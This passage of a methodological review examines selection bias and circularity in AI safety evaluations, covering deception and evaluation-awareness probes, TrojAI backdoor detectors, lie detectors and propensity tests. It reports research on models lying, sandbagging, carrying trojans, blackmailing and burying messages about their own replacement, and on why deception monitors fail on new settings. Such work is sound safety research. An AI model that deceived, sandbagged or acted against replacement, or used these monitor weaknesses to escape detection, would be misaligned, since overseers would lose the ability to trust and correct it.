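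Selection on the test data sometimes makes no difference to the conclusion. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), whose method Nayan and colleagues followed, compared six probes on one dataset, each at its best layer. It chose the probe that generalised best across several datasets, which had an AUROC of 0.816 on this one, although another probe scored 0.829. It then described control experiments on the same dataset as further validation of the choice, but the 0.816 reported there repeats the original result and adds no evidence. Still, random probes scored only 0.517 and a classifier based on prompt length 0.584. Even a search over 80 independent layers on 400 questions would raise the AUROC by only about 0.05 by chance, too little to explain the probe's lead over these controls.

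*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem. It compares 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data and picks the earliest layer with the highest score, so the choice "cannot bias the evaluation sets". The chosen layer may suit the training data better than the test data, as it did for Mishra and colleagues. The test score will then be lower, but it is the score a user of the probe would get.

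### Choosing the instruction pair

Choosing the best instruction pair can raise a probe's score more than choosing the best layer. In Natarajan and colleagues' analysis of 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in scores. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the pair accounted for 71.0% and the layer for 5.8%. They then fixed the other settings on Gemma and compared pairs. Sixteen pairs each targeted one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies, and 34 more varied the wording of a general instruction to be honest or dishonest.

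The single probe chosen on validation data beat the baseline by 0.032 in average AUROC over the ten deception datasets. Using each dataset's own test labels to pick the best deception-type probe raised the average to 0.797, which is 0.108 above the baseline and more than triples the apparent gain.

Even the gain of 0.032 involves some overlap between validation and test data, because the validation samples came from three of the ten test datasets. AI Liar, Convincing Game and Instructed Deception each supplied 25 honest and 25 deceptive samples. Natarajan and colleagues list only 54 samples for AI Liar. If that is the full number, setting 50 aside left four for the test. Convincing Game was also of little use for choosing among the candidates, because the baseline already scored 0.984 on it, which left them little room to differ.

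Natarajan and colleagues stress that some deception-type probe beat the baseline on each of the ten datasets. This is weak evidence, because even if the 16 probes and the baseline were all equally good, at least one probe would beat the baseline on a given dataset with probability 16/17, or 94%. If the datasets were independent, this would happen on all ten more than half the time.

The size of the gains is better evidence. On one dataset, where a model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the baseline scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, and the best probe scored 0.697. With 84 honest and 125 deceptive samples, picking the best of 16 equally good, independent probes would add about 0.06 by luck, so most of the 0.323 gain must be real. This dataset alone contributes 0.032 of the 0.108 average gain.

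Natarajan and colleagues generated 16 synthetic datasets, one for each type of deception, to show that a team could get such gains without looking at test labels. The probe built for each type beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on 8. Some scores were nearly perfect, including 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes, though they note that many other probes also did well on those datasets. The experiment supports the idea that a probe can target a type of deception, but the synthetic lies came from direct instructions to deceive in the way the probe was built to detect. In the ten original datasets, someone would first have to judge which type each one contains, and the experiment doesn't test that step. It therefore can't confirm that 0.797 is achievable on those datasets, although Natarajan and colleagues say it does.

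Their other defence is stronger. They split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half, and checked its rank on the other, repeating this with ten random splits. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases and in the top three in 67%, compared with 6% and 19% by chance. This is the right experiment, but they report only ranks and rank correlations, not the chosen probe's gain in AUROC on the second half, which is the figure that should replace 0.108. Ranks are a poor substitute because six of the probes are near-duplicates whose outputs correlate at 0.84 to 0.97, so a probe may fall from first place to fourth with almost no loss in AUROC. Ranks can also hide a large loss, since a probe may stay first after losing much of its lead.

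The rank correlations allow a rough estimate of how much of the best probe's lead is luck. The probes' rankings on the two halves of the data had an average correlation of 0.69. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliable a measurement becomes when its length doubles, gives a reliability of 2 × 0.69 / (1 + 0.69), or 0.82, for the full datasets. This means about 18% of the variance between probes is noise, and the same share of a winner's lead over the average probe is luck. If the average deception-type probe is about as good as the baseline, roughly 0.02 of the 0.108 lead is luck and nearly 0.09 is real.

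The datasets vary widely around the average. On Instructed Deception, the same probe scored highest every time. On a dataset where models double down on earlier lies, the correlation was only 0.20, which implies that about two thirds of the top probe's lead is luck. The published gain for that dataset, 0.162, is one of the largest of the ten.

Even the real part of the gain is available only to a team that has labelled examples from the scenario it wants to monitor, or that correctly guesses the type of deception beforehand. Cooney and colleagues used the more varied training data from Natarajan and colleagues to train a general-purpose probe. Across the models they studied, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 with the original training data to 0.81 with the more varied data. On Gemma 2 9B, the model Natarajan and colleagues used to develop their prompts, it fell from 0.77 to 0.73. These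 results suggest that the smaller gain, from a single better probe, may not carry over to other tests. They don't contradict the gain of 0.108, which came from matching a probe to one type of deception.

### Choosing components of the activations

A probe can also improve by ignoring part of the activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars found that a probe trained on role-played lies transferred badly to a test of sandbagging and to one of two insider-trading tests. To choose which part of the activations to keep, they first reduced them to 100 principal components, the directions along which activations in the role-play data vary most. They then ran a greedy search, which starts with no components, adds the one that most improves the AUROC on the target test at each step, and stops when no addition gains more than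 0.001.

The probe's weights always came from the role-play data, but the search used labelled examples from the target tests to choose components. Yoo and Skapars ran the search inside five-fold cross-validation, choosing components on four fifths of the target data and scoring the probe on the remaining fifth, which contained new transcripts from the same scenario. The score rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. They call these figures an upper bound, "not an unbiased OOD estimate" (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data). This is accurate, because the figures show what is possible with labels from the target scenario.

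In a later comparison of ways to rank components, Yoo and Skapars ran the greedy search on each full target dataset to get one fixed set of components, then scored that set on the same data. This step is also circular at the level of examples, and it gives the greedy search an unfair advantage in the comparison. A search that ends with 14 components has tried about 1,400 combinations, so the scores could be greatly inflated, though the combinations overlap heavily. Yoo and Skapars say that the scores differ only slightly from the cross-validated ones.

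The most useful result for a new scenario comes from a method that used no target labels. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play examples that activated each component most and least, and asked it to rate how well the component would carry over to other kinds of deception. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs. A probe restricted to these scored 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.662 on sandbagging. Most of the improvement on insider trading therefore didn't depend on target labels, but about three quarters of the improvement on sandbagging did.

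### Setting the threshold

Researchers commonly set a detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless control examples. With 100 controls, the threshold lies between the highest and second-highest control scores, so its position depends on one or two unusual examples. When 1 control in 100 is flagged, the exact 95% interval for the true false-positive rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. On a service that handles a million harmless replies a day, that is between about 250 and 54,000 false alarms. With 10 flagged out of 1,000 controls, the interval narrows to 0.5%–1.8%.

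The catch rate is just as uncertain. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, and its scores for honest and deceptive transcripts follow normal curves of equal width. If its actual false positive rate is 1%, it catches 50% of the deceptive transcripts. At 0.03% it catches about 12%, and at 5.4% about 77%. Two teams with the same detector could publish very different catch rates "at 1%" just because they drew different controls.

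So far this is imprecision, not bias. Bias enters when the team tries to catch as many lies as possible by setting the threshold as low as it can while still flagging only one control. The threshold then sits just above the second-highest of the 100 control scores. A new harmless example will exceed it if that example ranks first or second among all 101, which has a probability of 2/101. The true false positive rate therefore averages about 2%, about twice the reported rate, for any detector. With 1,000 controls and 10 flagged, it averages 11/1,001, or 1.1%. The error will show up only if the team measures the false positive rate on controls it didn't use to set the threshold.

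Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy on the test data has a similar effect. For a useless detector tested on 100 honest and 100 deceptive transcripts, the best threshold gives an accuracy of about 54% on average, even though every threshold has a true accuracy of 50%. This error is smaller than most of those from choosing among probes, but the two add up when a team does both.

When Cooney and colleagues replicated a published deception probe, its catch rate on a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2% for a different reason. They could reproduce the 96% only by copying a discrepancy in the code that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released for their 2025 study. The probe scores each token, and the method as described averages these scores over each reply. The threshold should then be the value that 1% of the harmless replies exceed. Instead, the code used the value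 that 1% of all the tokens in the harmless replies exceeded, and applied it to the averages. When Cooney and colleagues calibrated the threshold on the averages, they got 73.2%.

Since the probe didn't change, a lower catch rate means that the corrected threshold is higher. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies. This is surprising because averages usually vary less than the single values behind them, which should have made the token threshold the stricter of the two. Differences in reply length could explain it. If 98 harmless replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, and two have five tokens each and high scores, the short replies make up 2% of the replies but only 0.05% of the tokens. They therefore have little effect on a threshold based on tokens, and both are flagged.

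This error was not circular. The calibration used harmless replies from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions, and nothing in the account by Cooney and colleagues suggests that anyone chose the method for its catch rate. The code measured the false positive rate in one unit and applied it in another. A separate validation set would not have prevented this, but counting the harmless replies that the detector flagged would have revealed it.

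Cooney and colleagues add that the original study had warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, caused large swings in the catch rate. This makes the catch rate a particularly bad basis for choosing a probe. Suppose 16 equally good, independent probes with normally distributed scores and a true AUROC of 0.95 are tested on 100 transcripts per class. Picking the one with the best AUROC inflates that AUROC by about 0.03. Picking the one with the best catch rate at a 1% false positive rate, with each threshold set on the same 100 honest transcripts, inflates the catch rate by roughly 0.2.

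## Testing detectors on familiar models and familiar kinds of misbehaviour

A team can avoid using the test labels in any of its choices and still report a score far too high for its claim. If new test transcripts share a prompt template, scenario or model with the training transcripts, a detector can score well by recognising those shared features.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model with lies and honest answers about 12 geography facts, then tested it on 12 facts from science and 12 from history. The AUROC was 1.000 on both, and training on science or history instead gave the same result. The test facts and subjects were new, but every lie came from the same prompt, which invited the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma accepts that the probe may have learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. A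 program that searched for the words "fiction game" would also have scored 1.000 on all six tests. Nyoma reports a lower average, 0.821, for tests that changed both the model family and the way of prompting the lie. That figure is better evidence that lies have something in common, because a probe could not reach it by recognising one template.

Researchers can remove some of these giveaways when they build the data. The deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, like those of Natarajan and colleagues, read a model's activations on a statement that is identical under an honest and a deceptive instruction, so the statement's wording can't reveal the label. The instruction can still reveal it, because a language model's activations at each token depend on all the tokens before it.

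For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the same study added difficult counterexamples. In 29% of its honest examples, the model agrees with a user who is right. A probe that detects only agreement can't separate these from the sycophantic examples, so it ranks them correctly half the time. Its AUROC would still be 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. The counterexamples lower such a probe's score, but a fairly high score doesn't show that a probe detects more than agreement.

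### TrojAI: new models from a familiar recipe

TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested detectors of trojans on a much larger scale. Trojans, also called backdoors, are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an image classifier might misread a traffic sign only when the sign has a red polygon stuck on it. IARPA assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from a supplier, can't inspect its training and must decide whether to trust it. Research teams therefore wrote programs that take in a model and output the probability that it contains a trojan.

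*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, reports 19,264 trained models, about half of them with trojans. They range from tiny networks for cybersecurity tasks to language models with up to nine billion parameters. Evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories built them in a series of rounds, each with its own task, types of model and triggers.

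In most rounds the evaluators divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training models and hid the other two sets from the teams. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on the test models without a network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A team could submit again roughly every 12 hours, so it could gradually fit its detector to the test models using only the scores. The evaluators used the holdout models to catch this, and ran detectors on them much less often. Round 4, an image classification round from February 2021, had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models.

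Reese and colleagues compared scores on the training, test and holdout models in round 4 to find out whether teams had fitted their detectors to particular models. Scores were often better on the training models than on the others, so some detectors had partly memorised the training models. Scores on the test models were not significantly better than on the holdout models, so there was no sign that repeated submissions had inflated the test scores. This evidence comes from a few teams' submissions in one round, which one of the teams never came close to passing. Elsewhere in the programme, combining several detectors raised test scores, but the gains did not always hold on the holdout models.

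The evaluators also ran the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, so the models differed only modestly between rounds, but many detectors did poorly outside their own round. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 and badly on rounds 2 and 4. The round 2 detectors from a team at Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers generalized slightly to round 3 and poorly to round 4, and none of that team's round 3 detectors did well on round 4.

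By round 4, the same team had detectors that worked well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as progress towards general detectors. It is weaker evidence than an old detector succeeding on a later round would be, because the training models from rounds 2 and 3 were already public when the team built its round 4 detectors. Old detectors generally did badly on later rounds, and that test is closer to what a buyer faces, which is trojans that nobody has published yet.

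The scoring rule may make these failures look worse than they are. The comparison between rounds uses cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. A detector that gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 and is right 80% of the time scores 0.93, which is worse. Some detectors may therefore have ranked the models of another round quite well and scored badly only because they were overconfident. IARPA later made AUROC its main measure to avoid this problem.

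A separate analysis found that many detectors worked well despite changes of architecture or source data, but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. These details have little to do with whether a model contains a trojan. The sensitivity suggests that teams had tuned their detectors to the way the evaluators built the models in each round.

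A language model round in April 2024 was scored by AUROC, so overconfidence can't explain its results. Four teams' best detectors each scored 1.0 on the 12 test models, in which every trojan worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, and the worst result was close to chance. Both sets are small, and the evaluators had picked each team's best submission by its test score, so selection may have inflated the test scores and may account for some of the drop. Selection can't easily explain the perfect scores, because a detector that assigned random scores to six clean and six trojaned models would have only a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly.

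Unusually thorough training in that round may explain more. The evaluators' models had learned the trigger phrases so well that one given "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer", completing its own trigger. A detector could search for such phrases, which may be harder to find in models with weaker trojans. The effect varies between rounds. The same check on a question-answering round lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05.

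Each example in the sequestered tests was a network that no team had seen, so the tests reused no examples or models. But the hidden models were made with the same recipe as the published ones, so the scenarios were too familiar. Keeping the test models secret stops a team from fitting its detector to those particular models, but it doesn't make them a different kind of model from the published ones. This weakness showed up only when the detectors were run on other rounds.

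### Lie detectors on new kinds of lies

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, ran a similar test for lies as part of a research fellowship at Anthropic. They asked models questions neutrally to record what they believed, then asked again under pressure, for example by casting the model as a company's press officer. A GPT-5 judge decided which of the contradictory answers were lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 such settings. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, training them on half of the kinds of lie and testing them on both halves.

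Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help with new ones. Transfer depended on surface resemblance. A detector trained on models that denied an ability in one task also detected models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies did not detect lies told in a role.

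Hopkins and colleagues suggest three explanations. A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, in which case training can't teach it to report that cause. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with the user when unsure. A model may also hold different beliefs while playing a role, which would make the label wrong.

Wrong labels could account for much of the low score on new lies. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.75. The GPT-5 judge changed about a quarter of the original labels. We can't tell from this how many errors remain, but Hopkins and colleagues find it hard to trust even their best labels. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the 0.95 would also be in doubt, because a detector could score that high only by predicting both the labelling errors and the lies, which would mean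 learning patterns specific to each setting.

A 2026 replication on five open models with one to nine billion parameters found a larger drop. The original deception probe, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. The replication used the same method and three of the original datasets, which covered role-played lies, concealed insider trading and sandbagging. Average AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out dialogues from the dataset used for training, but the average was 0.468 over the 30 tests on a dataset other than the training one.

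The role-play probes ranked the sandbagging answers the wrong way round. Their five AUROCs ran from 0.157 to 0.273, so an honest answer outscored a deceptive one in about four pairs out of five. The other 25 results average about 0.52, which is still close to chance. Reversing the scores would bring the AUROC on sandbagging to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a team would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them. The difference in format may explain the reversed ranking, since the role-play data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99, which suggests that the data contain an easy giveaway.

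The replication can't show how the original probe would behave, because the 70B model wrote all the text and the labels describe that model's lies. The smaller models only read the transcripts, so their activations may not contain any intention to deceive. The role-play probe that Yoo and Skapars tested also did poorly on sandbagging, but it did not reverse the ranking.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, provide a cleaner test on four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They studied how much an auditor gains from more data, larger probes and deeper access to a model. They trained on transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true and a hidden instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. They put all transcripts about the same statement in the same set, either training or test, and chose every setting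 by cross-validation within the training set. But the training and test transcripts used the same type of request and the same kind of instruction.

With the most data and the deepest access, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on new statements and 0.67 on other kinds of lie. These included denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question and picking a wrong option to avoid helping with an attack. On the wrong options, the probes were close to chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. On Llama, AUROC fell least for a game in which an instruction could also tell the model to lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect that instruction.

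The loss of 0.32 is about ten times as large as the inflation from selecting runs by test score in the same study. Goyal and colleagues ran each configuration 64 times, and their contour plots show the best test score from the 64. For small probes that read only the text of the reply, the best run beat the average by between 0.015 and 0.036. A reader who looked only for choices made on the test set would have missed the larger problem.

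Part of the 0.32 may reflect lies that are harder to detect. When a model gives a one-letter answer, for example, there may be little for any probe to find. Goyal and colleagues did not test this by training probes on the other kinds of lie. The replication on smaller models did train probes on every dataset, and they scored high within each.

### Evaluation awareness and the layout of a prompt

Probes for evaluation awareness face the same problem, because test prompts usually look different from ordinary users' prompts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its layout. She first trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with public benchmark questions as examples of testing and real users' requests as examples of ordinary use. The two sets matched in length.

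She then had another language model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options. For test prompts without the usual layout, she used the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue. She trained a second probe on all four groups of prompts, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as testing.

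| Prompts | Purpose | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Testing | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Testing | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified prompts almost entirely by their layout, regardless of their purpose. It almost never classified users' requests as testing when they were rewritten in academic language without the benchmark layout, so tone was not the cause. Testing the probe on more questions from the same two sources would have produced a nearly perfect score without revealing that it relied on layout.

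Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise context. Her evidence for this is much weaker, because she tested the probe on a random fifth of the prompts from the same four sources she used for training. A probe that had learned to recognise the sources instead would have scored equally well. The perfect score on MuTual suggests that this is what happened, since the opening line of a conversation gives little sign that someone is testing the model.

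Another experiment, which Devbunova ran for a different purpose, supports this reading. She tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. These prompts are meant to test models, but neither probe classified any of them as testing. Although the second probe had learned to ignore one misleading difference, it failed on the only new source of test prompts she tried. Her study covers only linear probes on one model, so it does not show whether other methods or larger models would do better.

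### Distribution shift or circularity

These findings show distribution shift rather than circular analysis if Hopkins and colleagues claim only that their detector finds the kinds of lie in its training data. The detector would presumably score about 0.95 again on new lies of those kinds.

A high score on Nyoma's test is not evidence that the detector can recognise lying in general, because the detector learns a cue in training and the test rewards the same cue. The null hypothesis for that broad claim is that the detector has learned nothing that lies in different settings have in common. A program that only searches for "fiction game" would fit this hypothesis and still score 1.000.

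Distribution shift and circularity can both affect one detector. Distribution shift explains why its score falls on new data, while circularity is the mistake of using the earlier score to support a claim about such data. Sometimes distribution shift is the whole explanation. Role-played lies and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) may have little in common inside a model, so a probe could learn to detect the first well and still miss the second. To check whether the probe learned the prompt template instead, a team can keep the kind of lie the same and change only the prompt. Nyoma proposes such a test, in which a probe trained on the fiction game would be tested on lies from a bluffing game. If the score collapses, the probe had probably learned the prompt. If the score holds on the bluffing game but falls on sandbagging, the two behaviours probably differ inside the model.

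For the broad claim, the number of kinds of lie matters more than the number of transcripts. If a detector's AUROC varies between kinds of lie with a standard deviation of 0.15, then its average over six new kinds has a standard error of about 0.06, even with thousands of transcripts of each.

Familiar tests can also lead a team to choose the wrong detector. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC on familiar lies from about 0.94 to 0.99 for the largest probes with the deepest access. On new kinds of lie, the average AUROC at that level of access rose slightly to 0.701 with 300 transcripts, then fell to 0.668 with 3,000, although more data helped in some combinations of model and lie. A team that chose the amount of data by its score on familiar lies would have picked 3,000 transcripts and, on average, ended up with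 a worse detector for new ones.

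## Building test scenarios by searching for misbehaviour

Models rarely misbehave in the first scenario a researcher writes. The first versions of the tests that Järviniemi and colleagues built at the UK AI Security Institute typically produced no misbehaviour. Researchers therefore revise a scenario until the model misbehaves, for example by adding a message that the company plans to replace the model. They then delete one feature, such as that message, and run the scenario again. If misbehaviour becomes rarer, the message may have been causing it, but regression to the mean could also explain the fall. The researchers kept this version because its rate of misbehaviour was high, and extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, even if the message has no effect.

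Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model could blackmail an employee, and the model has a 2% chance of doing so in each run, whichever version it gets. The researcher runs each version 50 times and keeps the one with the most cases of blackmail. Each version produces one case on average, but the highest count among the 20 averages 3.2, so the chosen version appears to have a rate of about 6%. The researcher then deletes the threat to replace the model, runs the scenario another 50 times and sees one case on average. Rerunning the unedited version would have produced the same fall of about two thirds, so the fall is not evidence that deleting the threat reduced blackmail.

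Fresh runs of both versions would remove this error but leave a subtler one. Models react to small details of wording, so the versions may really differ in how often they produce misbehaviour. Suppose the average version has odds of misbehaviour of 1 to 49, or 2%, and the logarithm of the odds varies between versions with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 20 versions typically lies 1.87 standard deviations above the average, which gives it a true rate of about 12%. Some of that advantage comes from an accidental fit between the threat and the rest of the text. If deleting the threat removes half the advantage in log-odds, the true rate falls to about 5%, and more runs will show the same drop. Deleting a harmless paragraph might have lowered the rate just as much. Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar point about shutdown resistance, which may reflect self-preservation or may only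 show that researchers can push a model into almost any behaviour with a carefully crafted prompt.

### The propensity study

In a study published in April 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. The environments are variations on six basic scenarios, and each gives the model a chance to act, without instruction, in a way that humans would disapprove of. In one, an assistant sorts a chief executive's messages and can bury one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can throw out a security alert about an AI.

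The researchers varied 12 factors. Six are strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model that misbehaves in order to achieve something:

- whether the instructions give it a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what humans want
- whether humans threaten to replace or restrict it
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would work
- whether its reasoning is private

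Three of the other six factors are instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour, acting independently and how to reason. The remaining three are the amount of irrelevant material, the date and the label on the model's reasoning section. With a few exceptions, every factor varied in every environment.

For each run, the researchers drew every factor's setting at random, independently of the others. They then fitted a logistic model:

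log(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

P is the probability of misbehaviour, b is a starting level for one model in one environment, and each c is the amount that a factor's setting adds. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to 50%. If the search for misbehaviour raised the rate equally in every setting, it would change b but not the estimated effects.

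Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly drawn settings and kept changes that raised the average rate, because testing only with the threat present would favour wording that works well with threats. They also drew the models at random to avoid tuning the scenarios to one model. Some environments needed about a dozen modifications or substantial rewriting, while others needed only a couple of modifications.

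This safeguard was incomplete because the random draws were uneven. For example, goal conflict was present in 75% of draws and a stated goal in 89%. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the search got more feedback from common settings, so their estimates for rarer settings may be too low, but they don't consider this a major limitation. Their results offer some support for that view. Misbehaving would have worked in 85% of draws, yet this factor had little effect, while goal conflict was less common and had one of the largest effects. Uneven draws alone would not produce that pattern. This evidence is inconclusive because the cues about whether misbehaviour would work were also subtler than the long discussions of goal conflict.

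The researchers also preregistered their questions and analysis, and they list their departures from the plan, such as dropping three expensive models. Preregistration limits which analyses researchers can choose, but it can't correct for a search that shaped the scenarios.

The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence. To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each group improved the logistic model's fit. They averaged the gain from adding the group first and the gain from adding it second. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the total improvement. Their share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data and showed no clear trend with capability.

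More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, especially Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. This finding relies heavily on one environment, in which a user tells the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as misbehaviour because the decision was urgent. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that the motive may have been benign. When they left out the four environments where misbehaviour was most debatable, including this one, the effects of stated goals and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The apparent trend is therefore weak evidence that capable models are more inclined to pursue goals against human wishes.

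Random settings also don't make the environments typical of real use. Järviniemi and colleagues say that optimising the environments for misbehaviour made them less representative and may have encouraged models to role-play. Some models noticed they were being tested. A judge found that Claude Opus 4.5 suspected or believed this in 30% of the transcripts checked.

### Comparing models

The choice of scenarios can also affect which model looks safer. In the propensity study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each misbehaved in about 9% of their samples. All of GPT-5's cases came from one environment, where a model compiling a review can fail to flag an incorrect automated decision. Some failures there may reflect confusion. Without that environment, GPT-5's rate would have been zero, as it had no cases in 5,309 samples from the other ten. With every environment weighted equally, GPT-5's rate is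 2.7% and Sonnet 4.5's is 9.4%. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly focus on the effects of factors and warn against firm conclusions about differences between models.

The bias is easier to measure when researchers select questions using one known model. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat popular misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently got right. This left 437 filtered questions, and they then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The table gives average truth scores, from 0 to 1. The filtered scores are calculated from the published scores for all questions and for the unfiltered ones.

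| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.144 | 0.284 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.217 | 0.258 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.238 | 0.287 |

The largest GPT-3 scores 0.094 below GPT-J, a model from another developer, on the filtered questions, but only 0.003 below it on the unfiltered ones. On the unfiltered questions it also scores 0.026 above the smaller GPT-3, although chance could explain a gap of that size on 380 questions. Even the unfiltered questions may be slightly biased against the largest GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning what it got wrong.

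Lin and colleagues' main finding, that larger models were generally less truthful, also holds on the unfiltered questions. On that set, scores in GPT-J's family fell from 0.384 for the smallest model to 0.287 for the largest. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the original questions probably did not cause their failures.

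In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models. To filter with a model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the questions that these classifiers usually answered correctly. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions. No model rose in the ranking when it had served as the filter, and all but the weakest fell several places.

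Stronger filters lowered every model's score. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after Phang and colleagues filtered with the strongest model. With scores so close together, small differences could reorder the ranking. Human annotators also disagreed most on the questions that remained. A search for misbehaviour could similarly favour scenarios like the chip purchase, where people may disagree about whether the model did anything wrong.

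Filtering test items with a weak model can also give false reassurance that a stronger model can't exploit them. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried to remove exam questions for Ukrainian judges that a model could answer from the four options alone. He hid the questions from Claude Haiku 4.5, showed it the options in eight random orders, and dropped every item it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 items left, Haiku scored 0.204, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 0.515 with the questions still hidden. Haiku's low score showed only that the filter had removed the items Haiku could answer from the options.

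Recent benchmarks often use several models as filters. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them for a useful comparison, so it kept the ten simulated workplaces where Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest average scores on the hardest tasks. This spreads the disadvantage across three companies' models, but a fourth company's model may still look better than it should by comparison.

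*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) used a stricter rule. Exact-answer questions qualified only if every model in a panel that included GPT-4o and o1 got them wrong. The panel therefore initially scored zero on these questions by design. Regression to the mean then raises the score on later tests, which the paper warns is low but non-zero because models don't always repeat their answers.

Spreading a search evenly over models is difficult because some are harder to provoke. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) aimed to find 50 questions per attribute for each target model. Less biased models yielded fewer before the search stopped after 20 rounds, and the paper used a Qwen model to fill the gap for questions about race. The finished set may therefore reflect the weaknesses of the most easily provoked models.

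Filtering test questions can also favour the models used to filter them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions only if at least two of five model families refused them. It then compared those families with three models not used in the filtering, and attributed a large difference to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. That may be right, but an advantage from the filtering would also raise those models' scores. An unfiltered set of questions, like the one in *TruthfulQA*, would help separate the two explanations.

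### Existence and rates

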